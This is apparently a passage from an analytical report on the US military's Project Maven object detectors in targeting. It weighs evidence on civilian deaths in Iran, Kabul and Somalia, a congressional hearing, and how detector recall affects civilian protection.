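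The published evidence suggests that the targeting relied on old intelligence. The school building was once part of a neighbouring naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016. Officers at US Central Command set the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to preliminary findings reported by The New York Times (2026). The Washington Post (2026) also described a probable intelligence error on the target list.

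Human review also seems to have failed. The Pentagon's target-development software contained warnings that the intelligence needed rechecking, and officials bypassed them for "expediency", according to CNN's sources as relayed by The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A CNN report carried by KEYT says the failures went back years and involved several layers of potential missteps.

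Associated Press (2026) reported that investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, but that by early July the Pentagon had neither formally released them nor directly accepted blame. Just Security notes that no one has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error. Nothing published shows that a detector missed the children or mislabelled the school, or even that anyone ran a detector on recent images of the site. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence was itself a failure to take all feasible precautions. That argument holds whether or not AI was involved.

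There is similarly little public evidence on whether an algorithm contributed to a US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed an aid worker and nine other civilians. Observers had mistaken water jugs being loaded into a car for explosives. Just Security raises the possibility that an algorithm trained to spot car bombs flagged the car, but acknowledges that it is impossible to know how the target was selected. The official investigation cited confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects.

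### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, the news site The Intercept published *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis done with Airwars, a group that records civilian harm. It compares alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017, and argues that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives The Intercept's figures; the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

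| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, 35 more than before, and the actual increase was 54. The change from one strike in seven to one in five is small and could be due to chance, given how few strikes there were.

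The comparison also can't separate Maven's effect from the effects of other changes. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which relaxed the rules for strikes there. The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed, and that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in a large enough sample of cases. *Maven's dawn*, the version of the analysis on Airwars' website, notes that the number of strikes Maven's algorithms aided in Iraq and Syria remains classified (Shabibi, 2026).

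The analysis does describe one detection that led directly to a strike. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that people watching the area had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat. He told the US broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected the claim.

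Even on Barakat's account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, which would have counted as a success in a recall figure for vehicles. The fatal mistake was to treat the people inside as hostile, and the published account doesn't show that a wrong label from the detector led to that decision.

### The September hearing and the military's replies

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The listed witnesses came from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, and none were from the Pentagon or an AI developer (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military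 Domain*).

Published figures give some support to the witnesses' concern about speed. US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times as many as they could process before Maven. One person checking them all would have had 86 seconds for each. Many people share the work, so the real time per target is unknown. The journalist Katrina Manson, whose book revealed much of Maven's history, told GZERO Media (2026) that the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has also cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians.

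The military replies that commanders always make the final decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth defended AI in targeting to a Senate committee by saying "we absolutely have to stay ahead" (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). In a video Palantir posted in March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, called the Maven Smart System "revolutionary" for combining work that had been spread over eight or nine systems, according to a CNN report on ABC 17 News.

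Those statements are about speed and responsibility, and none includes an error rate. The Pentagon may not always be able to supply one. Tech Policy Press reported that when the Pentagon was asked about strikes in Iraq in 2024 that killed civilians, it said it could not determine whether AI had been used. Without a record of that, investigators can't trace a wrongful strike to a failing class or rule one out.

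### Whether detectors protect civilians

The case for using detectors in targeting is that software can search far more imagery than people can. Task & Purpose reported that Joseph Votel, a retired general, supports AI in target selection for that reason, while David Deptula, another retired general, stresses the difference between AI that supports attacks and AI that controls them. A detector keeps checking the edges of the frame while analysts concentrate on the target. In Syria this revealed a vehicle to attack, but it could also reveal a family walking towards a building that a missile is about to hit. The one published test with a civilian class, on the Military Assets Dataset, suggests that detectors can find civilians fairly well in photographs like those they trained on.

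Critics reply that faster targeting leaves less time to check targets and that operators tend to defer to the software. Human Rights Watch (2026), which has documented Israel's use of automated tools in Gaza, has campaigned for more than a decade to keep meaningful human control over decisions about force. An increase in strikes can also outweigh any gain in accuracy. For civilian deaths in Somalia to stay at 25 while strikes rose from 64 to 153, deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58 per cent.

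The harm a detection error can do depends on how the boxes are used. If the detector proposes targets, a civilian labelled "soldier" may die. If its boxes can only delay or stop a strike, a false alarm causes a delay and perhaps the loss of a target. The second use seems much safer, and a detector could be useful for it even with a recall that would be unacceptable for the first.

But analysts could take a screen without civilian boxes as proof that no civilians are there. Suppose a detector has a 90 per cent chance of finding each civilian, independently of the others, and five are standing near a target. It will almost certainly find at least one, which is enough for a warning, but it has a 41 per cent chance of missing at least one and giving too low a count. If the same smoke or tree cover hides all five, it may find none. It also won't draw boxes around people inside a building.
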